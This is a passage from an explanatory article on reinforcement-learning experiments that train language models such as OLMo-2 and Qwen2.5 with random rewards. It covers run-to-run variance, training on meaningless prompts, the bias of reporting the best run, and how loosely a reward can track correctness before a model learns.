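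Mao and colleagues chose six statistical tests before the main runs, and only one gave a significant result after they corrected for the number of tests. On the earlier checkpoint's answers, the later checkpoint's accuracy moved up or down by an average of 13.6 points, compared with 1.8 for the earlier checkpoint. So the evidence that the later checkpoint changes more is stronger than the evidence that it improves more.

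The scoring rule also affects this comparison. The earlier checkpoint often answered a question and then invented another one, and the main rule could take its answer from the invented question. When Mao and colleagues ignored everything after the start of a new question, the earlier checkpoint's starting accuracy was 41.5 per cent and the later one's was 14.5. Training lowered the earlier checkpoint's average to 28.8 or 21.2 per cent, depending on the set of answers, and raised the later one's to 38.4 or 39.3. By this measure, the earlier checkpoint responded strongly to random rewards and got worse. Under both rules, though, the two checkpoints responded differently to the same answers and rewards.

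### Training on questions that mean nothing

Mao and colleagues next asked whether the training questions need to make sense. They took a checkpoint from the end of mid-training and replaced each question with random tokens. In one version they kept the instruction to solve the mathematics problem and show the reasoning. In the other, the whole prompt was random. The test always used real problems, on which the checkpoint started at 20.5 per cent. Each row covers 32 runs:

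| Training prompt | Average accuracy after | Range | Gained over 10 points | Ended at 5% or less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction and real question | 14.0% | 0–78.0% | 3 | 15 |
| Instruction and random tokens | 17.5% | 0–68.5% | 4 | 8 |
| Random tokens only | 20.4% | 14.5–23.0% | 0 | 0 |

With the instruction, the model could improve greatly even when this training included no real problems, but it was more likely to collapse. Its average accuracy fell whether the questions were real or random. Without the instruction, its accuracy hardly changed.

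The likely reason is that the instruction makes the model write something like a mathematical solution, so random rewards alter how it writes solutions, whereas with a wholly random prompt they alter how it continues nonsense. The trained parameters changed by about the same amount in both cases. The comparison is imperfect because the wholly random prompts also excluded digits and words such as "solve" and "answer".

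Qwen2.5-7B showed a similar pattern in eight runs of each kind, ending between 0 and 91.5 per cent with the instruction and between 43 and 51 per cent without it. Mao and colleagues also cite an experiment by Clay and others in which random rewards improved Qwen2.5-Math when the prompts were mathematical, but improved it little on MATH when the prompts came from general conversations.

### What the best run can show

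When results vary this much, the best of several runs is a poor guide to what a single run will do. In the version with the instruction and random tokens, 4 of 32 runs, or one in eight, gained more than 10 points. If that is the true rate, the best of eight runs will show such a gain about 66 per cent of the time, and the best of 32 about 99 per cent of the time.

Mao and colleagues also trained each of 12 mid-training checkpoints eight times with random rewards on real arithmetic questions. The best run reached 89.5 per cent accuracy, and 15 of the 96 runs finished at 50 per cent or more. But 56 finished below their starting point, and the average gain over all 96 was about 3.7 points. With correct rewards, 45 of 48 runs on the same checkpoints finished above 90 per cent.

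A high best score shows that the model can reach that level after this kind of training. Reaching it was much harder from earlier OLMo-2 checkpoints, and none of 200 random-reward runs from pre-training checkpoints finished at 50 per cent. Mao and colleagues take this as a sign that the later checkpoints had abilities they were not yet using. Some of the improvement may be in how the model presents its answers, since none of the 15 high-scoring runs reached 50 per cent when the answer had to be in the requested format.

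Choosing the best run also reintroduces information about which answers are correct, because someone has to mark the test to know which run did best. The coin tosses contain no such information. Choosing one of eight runs conveys at most three bits, since 2³ = 8. That is very little information about mathematics, but it can be enough to pick a model that scores 80 per cent over one that scores 2 per cent.

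### Change without teaching

Random rewards can't teach a model which answers are correct, even if the model improves during training. If we train the same starting model twice, with the same questions, coin tosses and other random choices, but give the second run a false answer key, both runs produce the same answers, rewards and final model, because training never uses the key.

It doesn't follow that the model stays the same. Policies can drift even when the average update is zero. Mao and colleagues give an approximation for any smoothly varying measure f of the model's behaviour:

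average change in f ≈ ½η² × tr(H × C)

Here η is the learning rate, H describes how f curves as the parameters change, and C describes how widely the random updates vary in each direction. The trace, tr, adds up their combined effect. C depends on the answers the model writes, which depend on the model and the prompts. Random rewards therefore disturb different behaviour in different models, and the average effect can be good or bad.

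Accuracy also cannot fall below zero, so a checkpoint that starts at 13.5 per cent can lose at most 13.5 points but can gain up to 86.5. A few lucky runs can therefore outweigh many unlucky ones in the average.

This view removes some of the apparent conflicts. Wu and colleagues found that training was unstable and gave no reliable gain on new problems, and Mao and colleagues saw the same in most of their runs. The two groups disagree about whether spurious rewards can only bring back memorised answers. Mao and colleagues occasionally saw large gains on newly generated problems, which memory of specific answers is unlikely to explain, although it may still explain much of Qwen's gain on MATH-500.

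The disagreement over clipping is partly about whether the gains to be explained are occasional or consistent. Mao and colleagues saw occasional gains without clipping, so clipping isn't needed for those. It could still explain why Shao and colleagues' clipped runs improved at every non-zero reward probability they tried, since it gives the drift a direction. But Oertell and colleagues found that GRPO lowered the same model's accuracy, so the drift doesn't reliably lead to improvement.

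The results differ more sharply for methods without clipping, where accuracy stayed flat in Oertell and colleagues' experiments but swung widely in Mao and colleagues'. Noise may explain the difference, since Mao and colleagues updated the model on only four answers at a time, and averaging over more answers makes random updates smaller. None of their 15 runs with groups of eight answers gained more than 10 points. However, in an exploratory set of 1,224 runs, groups of four and eight produced gains about equally often.

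The results for Llama also differ. Shao and colleagues found no benefit from random rewards, but Chen and colleagues reported gains. Mao and colleagues ran Llama eight times with the instruction and random tokens. One run rose from 25.5 to 64 per cent, and three ended at 3 per cent or less. When outcomes vary this much, studies with only a few runs could easily reach opposite conclusions.

A reward needs very little connection to correctness before it starts to teach. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of faulty reward checkers, measure the connection as

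J = 1 − (share of wrong answers rewarded) − (share of right answers refused)

Rewards assigned by a fair coin have J = 1 − ½ − ½ = 0. In one study in the survey, researchers reversed the rewards for 40 per cent of the questions, which lowers J to 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.8 to 72.0 per cent on MATH-500, close to the 75.9 per cent with correct rewards. When they reversed half of the rewards, so that J was 0, the model did not learn.

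Random rewards can also undo gains from training with correct rewards. Mao and colleagues trained the checkpoint from early mid-training with correct rewards for 50 updates, then with random rewards for 450. In one of the five runs, accuracy fell from 90.5 per cent after 100 updates to 3.0 per cent after 500.
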